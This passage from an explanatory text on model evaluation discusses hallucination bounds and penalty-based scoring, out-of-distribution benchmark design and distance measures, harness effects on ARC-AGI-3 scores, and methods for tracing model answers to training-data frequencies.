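In the invented test above, neither the document nor the model's memory was right on 12 questions. The best a system can do on those is decline to answer, but language models often give a specific answer instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

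In the paper, Kalai and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, give a two-part explanation. One part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. They assume that this text contains no errors. A model can learn the rules of spelling and grammar from such text, but it can reliably state a fact such as a person's birthday only if that fact appeared in the training text.

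They estimate how often the model will lack the fact. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once, here 20%, as the chance that the next item will be new. When so many birthdays appear only once, many others must be missing from the sample altogether. About 20% of further mentions would therefore concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. A model that imitates the text well will state dates for these people as often as the text does, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

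The people mentioned once are not themselves the difficulty, because the model could memorise their birthdays. They are only a gauge of how many others are missing. In the formal version, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate of a model trained on $N$ examples satisfies

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;s-\delta-\frac{2}{K}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

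Here $s$ is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, which is 364 if all the questions ask for birthdays. The term $\delta$ measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities depart from actual frequencies. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and a million examples, the formula gives a lower bound of only about 8% on the error rate. With 100 million examples, the bound is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so for large $N$ the bound cannot be much improved.

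Capitals of countries appear many times in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the formula gives no reason to expect errors. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong. The formula also agrees with PopQA's finding that models are weakest on obscure subjects.

The theorem does not make such errors unavoidable in a finished product. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never produce a false statement. It would also imitate ordinary text poorly, which makes $\delta$ large enough that the bound allows it to make no errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the argument, stresses that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain, while perfect accuracy is impossible because some questions have no available answer.

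### Scoring that allows a model to decline

The other part of the explanation is how models are scored after pretraining. Developers could train a model to decline when it lacks a fact, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Under that rule, a guess with a 1% chance of success has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit.

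They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question. The model gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If its answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t=0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, evidently a slip.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should decline. In the invented test, a system that chose perfectly between document and memory but also answered the 12 hopeless questions would score 88 − 36 = 52, compared with 88 if it declined them. Plain accuracy is 88 either way.

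The published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment that tests a simple safeguard on four leading models, using the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. Each model answered a question twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table shows the results in percent when the prompt did not mention any scoring rule. The rates of wrong answers were calculated by subtraction from the published scores and may be off by a point.

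| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the safeguard raised the score of all four models. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, it also raised their accuracy slightly, but it was not quite the same safeguard because the models used the two attempts to select the better answer instead of declining.

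Stating the scoring rule also changed the models' behaviour. When the prompt didn't describe the scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt included an instruction to make its best guess, so a tester who saw only the 37% would have underestimated how much it had memorised. All four models remained overconfident even when the prompt stated the rule. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each had a negative score without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored higher.

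### Objections to the argument

The theorem makes assumptions that are far from ordinary text. It treats facts as random and independent, each with a single wording, and the training text as free of errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that looser assumptions would only raise the error rate, and cite later experiments that largely confirm the link with the singleton rate. *Innovation* (2026) points to a different limitation in Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the framework, which defines a fact as any statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. An outdated name for the president would therefore not count as a hallucination if the source contained it, but a true statement missing from the source would.

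The theory also fails to predict invented references, which have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Authors publicise their books and articles, so most references appear several times on the web, and the singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues concede the problem and suggest that neural networks may store references poorly. If so, counting how often facts appear in the training data is not enough to predict where a model will make things up.

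The claim about incentives rests on less direct evidence. The experiment shows that a safeguard can lower a headline score, but it doesn't show that developers have rejected safeguards for this reason. The researchers also admit that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model might decline sensibly in a test that announces the penalty and still present guesses as facts in conversation. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or declined also leaves out hedged answers such as "probably in the autumn", which may be more useful than a guess or a refusal.

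Penalising wrong answers still seems better than measuring plain accuracy for any use in which a false answer does more harm than no answer. But models that behave very differently can get the same score. A model that declines every question gets zero, and so does one that answers every question and is right exactly as often as the threshold requires. Testers should therefore also report the shares of right, wrong and declined answers.

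### Artificial noise and real work

The distractors in these benchmarks often differ from the noise in real documents. In the problem about Jessica and Claire, Jessica was four twenty years ago, so the distractor makes Claire's father twelve at that time and fourteen when Claire was born. An attentive reader might discard the distractor just because it is odd. In GSM-DC, every sentence follows one of a small number of templates, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the variety of language. Real files contain earlier drafts, near-duplicates and figures for the wrong year, which all look much like the relevant material.

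Errors in real documents can also come with signs that help a reader catch them, such as an old date, a careless source or a conflict with other documents. A good document in which a tester has changed one number lacks most of these signs, so models might do better in practice than in *ClashEval*. They might also do worse, because several real documents can repeat the same plausible error.

When a program generates a maths problem, it can label exactly which sentences are irrelevant. Relevance is harder to establish in real documents, because two lawyers reading the same file may disagree about which sentences matter, and a passage can help without containing any part of the answer, as the sentence about Russian shows. One way to measure the effect of real noise would be to ask several experts to mark the passages that matter in files from actual work, then compare a model's accuracy on the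 full files with its accuracy on the marked passages alone. This would cost far more than generating problems from templates, and where the experts disagreed about a passage, it would be unclear whether the model was right to use it.

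## Building tests that lie outside the training distribution

Testers can take a whole test set, unaltered, from a source that contributed nothing to the training data, such as another hospital. They then don't have to write changes to each question. Details the model memorised from the training hospitals' images, and patterns that hold only in those hospitals, will not help it on the new set.

### Holding out a whole group

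To build such a test, the tester picks a property that varies across the data, trains on some of its values and tests on the others. *WILDS* splits wildlife photographs by camera, pictures of wheat fields by country, and program code by repository. It splits satellite images by date, with those from before 2013 in the training set and those from 2016 or later in the test set. Other benchmarks hold out an image style, for instance by training on cartoons and testing on photographs, or a family of tasks, such as one type of puzzle.

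A random split would be much easier for the model. Wildlife cameras take pictures in sequences, so nearly identical pictures could end up in both the training and test sets, and a model could do well by recognising the tree behind the animal.

The tumour dataset in *WILDS*, Camelyon17, is a good example of the full design. It contains 50 microscope slides of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, cut into about 450,000 small patches. The model has to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Half the patches do, so guessing would score 50%. Three hospitals supply the training data. The fourth supplies a validation set, which developers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The fifth supplies the test set, and the researchers chose it because its patches looked the most distinctive. The patches probably vary between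 hospitals mainly because each hospital stains its tissue differently.

| Patches from | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over 10 training runs |
|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals (patches not used in training) | 93.2 | 5.2 |
| The fourth hospital | 84.9 | 3.1 |
| The fifth hospital | 70.3 | 6.4 |

Developers use the fourth hospital to choose settings so that the fifth remains unseen. Because the settings were chosen to do well on the fourth hospital, its 84.9% somewhat overstates performance on an unseen one.

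Accuracy at the fifth hospital might be low only because its patches are harder. To check this, the researchers moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Adding a slide to the training set does not make the other nine easier, so the 12-point gain must come from greater familiarity with the hospital. The standard error of this gain, from variation between runs, is about 4 points. One slide is a small sample of a hospital's work, so the full effect of unfamiliarity is probably larger.

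The size of the measured drop depends on the comparison. Another *WILDS* dataset, RxRx1, contains microscope pictures of cells, and the model must identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. Accuracy was 35.9% on new pictures from the training batches and 29.9% on new batches of experiments, a drop of 6 points. But the new batches contained fewer cells of a rare and difficult type, which made them easier. A model trained with half of the pictures from the new batches, in place of some of the original training data, scored 39.8% on the other half. The drop due to unfamiliar batches was therefore about 10 points rather than 6.

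Holding out a group does not guarantee a demanding test, because the group may closely resemble the training data. Images from a new camera, for example, barely differ from the training images if its forest is much like those around the 200 training cameras. By design, *WILDS* includes datasets in which the shift lowered accuracy and excludes others in which it did not, such as restaurant and shop reviews by new users. Its ten datasets therefore cannot be used to estimate how often real shifts lower accuracy.

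A held-out group can also share an accidental pattern with the training data. In RxRx1, 1,108 of the treatments always appear in the same four sets of 277, so identifying a few treatments on a plate narrows down the rest. The best entries in a public competition on the original data reached nearly perfect accuracy on new batches, partly by exploiting this arrangement. The arrangement comes from how the laboratory scheduled its experiments, so it would be useless for cells from elsewhere.

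### Measuring the distance

Each of the measures of shift that Ilievski and colleagues list can mislead. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares how often each kind of input occurs in the training and test data. If $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ the test distribution,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Suppose a laboratory sorts its slides into three shades of stain, and moving a slide to the next shade counts as one step.

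| Source | Pale | Medium | Dark | KL divergence from training | Wasserstein distance from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital A | 10% | 45% | 45% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Hospital B | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.53 | 0.35 |

For hospital A, the KL divergence is 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.10) = −0.15 + 0 + 0.68 = 0.53. It is the same for hospital B because the formula ignores the order of the shades. The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account, so it is larger for hospital A, where 35% of the slides have moved two steps, from pale to dark, than for hospital B, where 35% have moved only one.

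The KL divergence is also very sensitive to anything new. If 1% of a hospital's slides had a purple stain that never occurs in the training data, the divergence would be infinite, even if the other 99% matched perfectly. With $P$ and $Q$ swapped, it would be about 0.01. The Wasserstein distance stays small in this case, but someone has to decide how far purple is from dark.

Both measures also depend on which features the tester includes. A change in the width of the white margin around each slide could produce a large distance without affecting the model. A few green oranges would barely change the distance, but the classifier that tells oranges from avocados by colour would misclassify them.

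Another method uses a neural network to turn the test and training items into lists of numbers, then finds each test item's nearest neighbour in the training data. Distance in this feature space depends on what the network responds to. If it responds mainly to backgrounds, the nearest neighbour of a cow on sand may be a camel on sand, and the picture will seem familiar because the distance is small.

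For text, the usual measure is perplexity. If a model gives the two words of a phrase probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. But a new kind of problem written in everyday words can have low perplexity, and a list of random serial numbers can have high perplexity even if it was in the training data.

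The choice of features can matter more than the formula. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) compared an image network trained on ImageNet's correct labels with one of the same design trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. For each class of picture, they recorded which connections contributed most, then calculated the KL divergence between classes. The average was 0.365 with correct labels and 0.012 with shuffled ones, close to the 0.008 of an untrained network. When the network trained on correct labels was given stylised pictures of the same kinds of object, the average was only 0.064. Three other measures, including one based on the network's final outputs, gave inconsistent results and in some cases put the classes further apart in a network that had memorised shuffled labels than in one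 trained on correct labels.

These distances are between classes rather than between training and test data, and only two network designs were trained on shuffled labels. But relying on a single measure of shift carries the same risk. A large distance is a reason to test a model on the new data, but the test is still worth running when the distance is small.

### Accuracy on the line

For many distribution shifts, a model's accuracy on data from the training distribution is a very good guide to its accuracy on data from outside it. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on both kinds of data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. The $R^2$ value in the table is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

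| Training data | OOD test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | New photographs collected in much the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in much the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
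| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

OOD accuracy was usually lower, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, the length of its training or the amount of training data moved it along the line rather than off it. The CIFAR-10 line also held for very different kinds of model, including nearest-neighbour methods, which store the entire training set and compare new pictures with it. We therefore can't tell how much a model memorised from its position on the line.

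The axes of the plot use the probit scale, which converts a percentage into standard deviations of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which a straight line appears on this scale. Two classes, labelled +1 and −1, have their centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, and examples scatter around them with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has an accuracy of

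$$\operatorname{acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations back into a percentage. The shift changes the centre to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\operatorname{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\operatorname{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert},$$

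where ID means in-distribution. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, so the last term shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. What remains is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a classifier with 95% accuracy inside the distribution would score about 87.5% outside it.

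The derivation holds only if the model's weights are independent of the direction of the shift. A model may therefore lie above the line if its additional training data contained information about the shift.

### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what the line predicts from its ID accuracy. Suppose ordinary models with 80% ID accuracy score 60% on the OOD test, and those with 95% ID accuracy score 80%. A straight line through these two points on the probit scale predicts an OOD accuracy of about 72% for a model with 90% ID accuracy. If that model scores 79%, its effective robustness is 7 points. An ordinary model with 95% ID accuracy has a higher OOD accuracy, 80%, but its effective robustness is zero.

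A developer choosing a model to deploy should normally prefer the one with 80%. Effective robustness measures whether a training method helps with the shift itself or just improves the model overall. Methods that succeed by either standard have been hard to find. *WILDS* tested three methods designed to handle differences between groups, and on most of its datasets none beat standard training on the OOD test. One of them raised accuracy at the three training hospitals from 93.2% to 95.4% but lowered it at the fifth hospital from 70.3% to 59.5%.

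### Exceptions to the line

Camelyon17 is a clear exception. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the fifth hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this spread, but strong random alterations of the training images reduced it. A hospital that chose a model by its accuracy elsewhere could get one that performed no better than chance on its own slides.

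Adding independent noise to each pixel also weakens the relation. When Miller and colleagues did this to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. This fits their mathematical model, in which the linear relation depends on the spread of the data keeping its shape.

Models trained on other data sometimes depart from the line. Fine-tuned ImageNet models stayed on it for the satellite images but followed a different trend for the wildlife photographs. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without training on CIFAR-10 lay above the line. They still did worse on the new CIFAR-10 photographs than on the originals, even though people do about equally well on both. The usual drop therefore comes partly from fitting the original dataset too closely and partly from the new pictures being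 harder for current methods.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that label noise combined with nuisance features, which carry no information about the right answer, can even make OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rises. The cow classifier that memorised random specks illustrates how this might happen. A model can use irrelevant features to memorise wrong labels with little loss of accuracy while those features behave as they did in training. If the models that do this most also have slightly higher ID accuracy, the models that seem best will lose the most accuracy when the irrelevant features shift.

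In-distribution accuracy is therefore a useful first guess at accuracy under a new shift of a familiar kind. It cannot replace testing on the new data, because nobody can tell from in-distribution scores alone whether they will predict accuracy at the next hospital well, as with the satellite images, or poorly, as with Camelyon17.

### When the training data cover the web

A test is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set. ImageNet-C, for years the standard OOD test, consists of ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur, bad weather or compression errors. Models trained only on ImageNet's clean photographs had to generalise to these pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that models trained on LAION, a huge collection of pictures from the web, no longer have to, because the web is full of blurred and badly compressed photographs. A high score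 on ImageNet-C may now mean only that the model saw many similar pictures in training.

The same doubt applies to CLIP, a model that learned from web pictures and their captions and did unusually well on many OOD tests designed for ImageNet models. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes an experiment that removed training pictures that were more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's own pictures were. Models trained on the rest lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than ImageNet models of similar ID accuracy. Near-copies of the test pictures therefore cannot fully explain CLIP's performance.

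The experiment does not show that the tests were out-of-distribution for CLIP. Removing the sketches most like those in a test leaves many others, from which a model can learn what sketches look like. A model that then recognises new sketches does generalise, but it has not been tested on an unfamiliar style. Li and colleagues cite later work which found that test sets defined by image style overlap with LAION.

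Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that should hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small, unrelated pictures with matching colours. The others cut it into bent vertical lines, cover it with geometric shapes or stickers, break it up with digital glitches, or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five levels of intensity. Their benchmark, LAION-C, contains more than 130,000 distorted pictures in 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs.

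The researchers give three reasons for thinking that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. A search of LAION easily turned up pictures like those in ImageNet-C. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and spreads of features in two sets of pictures, was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also scored much lower on LAION-C. This last reason is weak, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. They also set the highest intensity so that either people or one of the models would do no better than chance, so low scores at that level result from the design.

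Testing people helps to separate distortions that are merely strange from those that make a picture unrecognisable. Nineteen students classified distorted pictures in 11,400 trials, with 2.5 seconds per picture. The best of the 58 vision models equalled or beat the best of these students, whereas in earlier studies people had usually done better than models. The models' success is hard to explain by earlier exposure to the distortions, so it is better evidence of generalisation than a high score on ImageNet-C. It is weaker evidence of how they would perform in practice. Hospital pathology images, for example, do not arrive as mosaics, and *WILDS* stresses that robustness to artificial distortions does not always carry over to real shifts.

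Like the published templates for maths problems, LAION-C may not stay unfamiliar, since developers can now apply its six distortions to their training pictures.

### Environments that a model has to explore

Another way to get beyond the training data is to give the model a new situation with its own rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions, and then reach the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. The foundation keeps one set of games, called Semi-Private, out of public view.

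To play a game, a language model needs a harness, a program that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for models from every company and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The table shows Astra's scores in percent on the Semi-Private games at different reasoning settings.

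| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score and described it as the test's ceiling. Many reports compared this score with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its earlier coverage.

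The 36-point gap between the harnesses at maximum effort cannot come from anything Astra learned in training, because both used the same trained model. With the Standard harness, the model loses any reasoning it did not write down, so a failure may mean that it never discovered a game's rules, or that it discovered them and then lost track of them. According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter preserves the model's own work and adds no information about the games. The high score with the adapter is therefore good evidence that Astra can work out the rules of games it has not seen if it keeps access to its reasoning.

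The low scores in the Standard harness are harder to interpret. Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because a model that does not reason in hidden text puts more of its working into notes, which the harness keeps. If so, the score depends partly on how well a model takes notes, which is a useful skill but not what people usually mean by generalisation.

To tell whether an improvement comes from the model or the harness, a tester has to change one and keep the other the same. Doing this for Astra and Sol would take four scores, one for each model in each harness. ARC Prize's article on Astra has no score for Sol with the Provider Adapter, so we cannot tell how much of the difference between the two models would remain if both could keep their reasoning. The foundation now plans to publish clearly labelled results for both harnesses.

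The harness also affects comparisons with people. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. Counting actions is a good way to detect blind trial and error, which takes many actions, but it does not limit how much the model can reason between moves. In a further experiment, Astra could write and run its own programs, which the people could not. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

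The distance between the games and Astra's training data is unknown. The foundation has published other games in the same format, and a developer could train a model on these or on thousands of imitations. Such a model would still have to generalise to succeed on the Semi-Private games, but not as far. The games also have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most real situations. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

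### Adding a test of recall

Even a well-built out-of-distribution test measures only generalisation, so a system that must also recall facts needs a recall test too. Some tasks require the system to combine recall and generalisation.

Consider a system that helps nurses calculate doses of medicine. It has to recall how many milligrams of a drug to give per kilogram of body weight, which is a fact, and multiply this by the patient's weight, which is a rule. A suitable test would ask three questions about each of 100 drugs. One asks for the dose per kilogram. Another supplies that figure and asks for the dose for a patient much lighter than any in the training data. The last asks for that patient's dose without supplying the figure. Two invented systems might get these numbers of answers right:

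| Question | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the dose per kilogram | 95 | 70 |
| Calculate the dose from a supplied figure | 70 | 95 |
| Recall and calculate | 66 | 40 |

System 2 has the better OOD score (middle row), but system 1 is much better at the whole task. System 2 fails one part or the other on at most 30 + 5 = 35 drugs, so it can do both parts separately for at least 65. It gets only 40 right when it has to do them together, so it must also have trouble combining them, which can't be seen from either separate score.

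The report should therefore list the three scores side by side, along with the system's accuracy on patients like those in the training data. That accuracy shows whether a low OOD score comes from the unfamiliar patient weights or from generally poor arithmetic. All the tests should use the same harness, and the report should state whether the system could search for documents. If it could, a correct dose per kilogram may have come from a web page, and the recall score would be weak evidence of what the model had stored.

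## Tracing answers back to the training data

If a model's training data are public, a researcher can search them for the source of an answer. An exact copy of a test question is a clear warning sign, but most answers have no single source. Their words occur thousands of times in other texts, and the researcher has to judge whether the model followed those texts or worked the answer out. These studies compare how often something occurs in the data with the probability the model gives it. Because the model is already trained, researchers cannot remove a text and see what changes, as they did in the training experiments.

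### How STIM scores a word

*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced STIM, a method for finding memorisation in written-out reasoning. STIM scores individual tokens because one wrong token can make every later step wrong. In the paper's example, a hunter kills three times as many wolves as cougars. The model should multiply the 12 cougars by 3 but writes "3 * 3", and gets a total of 46 animals instead of 73.

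They used the 13-billion-parameter Instruct version of OLMo 2, an open model, and an index that counts phrases in its pretraining corpus, which they identify as Dolma 1.7. At each token, STIM takes the 20 candidates that the model considers most probable and counts how often each occurs in the corpus in a similar context. It ranks the candidates by probability and again by count, then calculates Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

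$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is 20. A score of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and a score near 0 that they are unrelated. With only five candidates, if the model's order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the corpus order is 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the score is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

STIM does this for three kinds of context. The local score counts how often each candidate directly follows the preceding words, using the longest run of those words that appears in the corpus followed by the token. The long-range score counts how often each candidate occurs alongside the five tokens in the question that most influenced the model's choice. The mid-range score does the same with five tokens from the answer so far. The highest of the three becomes the token's memorisation score.

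In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" occurred in a list, and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". For the token "5", the local score was 0.81, the mid-range score 0.24 and the long-range score 0.03. Li and colleagues infer that the model followed a common phrase instead of counting.

### Common and rare inputs

The researchers gave OLMo 2 four tasks, each in a common and a rare version. The applied maths task used the GSM8K questions, and the formula calculation task used only the arithmetic from their solutions. For the rare versions of these two tasks, the researchers made the numbers larger, turned them into decimals or wrote them in base 2. The rare version of the counting task had longer lists or less common fruit. In the capitalisation task, the model had to turn a lower-case string into a book title or, in the rare version, capitalise only the last word.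 The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Common, with reasoning | Rare, with reasoning | Common, direct answer | Rare, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied maths | 82.0 | 25.6 | – | – |
| Formula calculation | 89.8 | 39.3 | 33.3 | 11.3 |
| Counting | 43.1 | 19.2 | 40.5 | 21.4 |
| Capitalisation | 26.7 | 53.1 | 87.5 | 47.8 |

Li and colleagues write that reasoning widens the accuracy gap between common and rare inputs. For formulas, the gap grows from 22 points to about 50, but only because reasoning helps so much on the common ones. Reasoning also more than tripled accuracy on rare formulas. The model was 44% as accurate on rare formulas as on common ones when it reasoned, compared with 34% when it answered directly.

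Capitalisation is the exception. Reasoning cut accuracy on ordinary titles from 87.5% to 26.7%, and the model then did better on the rare version. Li and colleagues suggest that the model can recall a well-known title directly, while spelling out the steps gives it more chances to make a mistake. Title style may also be the harder rule, because it usually leaves words such as "and" in lower case, whereas "capitalise the last word" has no exceptions.

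### Memorisation scores of right and wrong answers

For each task and version, Li and colleagues sampled 200 right and 200 wrong answers. Using a model trained to grade reasoning, they picked the first faulty step from each wrong answer and the lowest-graded step from each right answer. Steps from right answers had higher memorisation scores than steps from wrong answers on common inputs, but lower scores on rare inputs. The researchers conclude that memorised patterns help the model with familiar problems and mislead it on unfamiliar ones.

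The paper plots this result for the 13-billion-parameter model. The averages in its appendix are for a smaller, 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which the researchers tested only on applied maths and capitalisation.

| Inputs (7-billion-parameter model) | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.392 | 0.356 | +0.036 |
| Rare | 0.443 | 0.468 | −0.025 |

These differences are small. If the two rankings of 20 candidates were unrelated, their correlation would still vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23. STIM keeps the highest of three such scores, so if the three were independent, the result would average about 0.19 without any memorisation. Averaging over hundreds of steps can reveal a real difference of 0.03, but the appendix gives no margins of error. Right answers also scored higher on rare inputs than on common ones, so a high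 score on a rare input is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

A high correlation can also arise without memorisation. Most sums on the web are correct, so "12" is probably the most frequent continuation of "15 − 3 =", and a model that calculates will also rank it first. In base 2, the most frequent continuation is often wrong, since 11 + 1 is 12 in most texts but 100 in base 2. Right answers would therefore agree with the corpus on common inputs and disagree with it on rare ones, whether or not the model had calculated them. The score also depends very little on the token that the model wrote. If the model's ranking of candidates matches the corpus ranking perfectly, swapping the model's top two candidates changes its answer but lowers the correlation only from 1 to 0.998.

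Rarity and difficulty are hard to separate here, as they were with altered tasks. Base 2 arithmetic needs longer strings of digits, and a longer list gives the model more chances to miscount. The 25.6% for rare applied maths combines the results for all three changes to the numbers, so it does not show how much of the loss came from base 2. Some of the new questions are also strange. Whole numbers were divided by 100 to make decimals, so a question about ten new CDs becomes one about 0.1 of a CD.

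STIM is more convincing as a tool for finding errors. In faulty steps of applied maths, the highest-scoring token was one of the wrong tokens 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a token picked at random. Across all four tasks, the figures were 31.2% and 14.2%. Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because it often lands on a word such as "killed", while arithmetic errors are mostly in the numbers. Always picking a number might also do well. The local score was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens on common applied maths questions and 47% on rare ones.

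### Factual questions and reasoning tasks

While STIM compares candidates for a single token, *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades et al., 2024) compares whole sets of test questions to see whether a model gives higher probability to right answers that are more common in its training data. It mainly uses the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text.

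For each task, they paired phrases from the questions with phrases of related meaning from the answers. They then estimated how strongly the corpus links a question phrase $s^x$ to an answer phrase $s^y$:

$$P(s^y\mid s^x)=\frac{C(s^x,s^y)}{C(s^x)}$$

Here $C$ is the number of occurrences in the corpus. A pair occurs when both phrases appear in the same document, however far apart. If "capital of France" occurred 10,000 times and 6,000 documents contained both that phrase and "Paris", the estimate would be 0.6. Wang and colleagues define distributional memorisation as the rank correlation between these estimates and the model's own probabilities.

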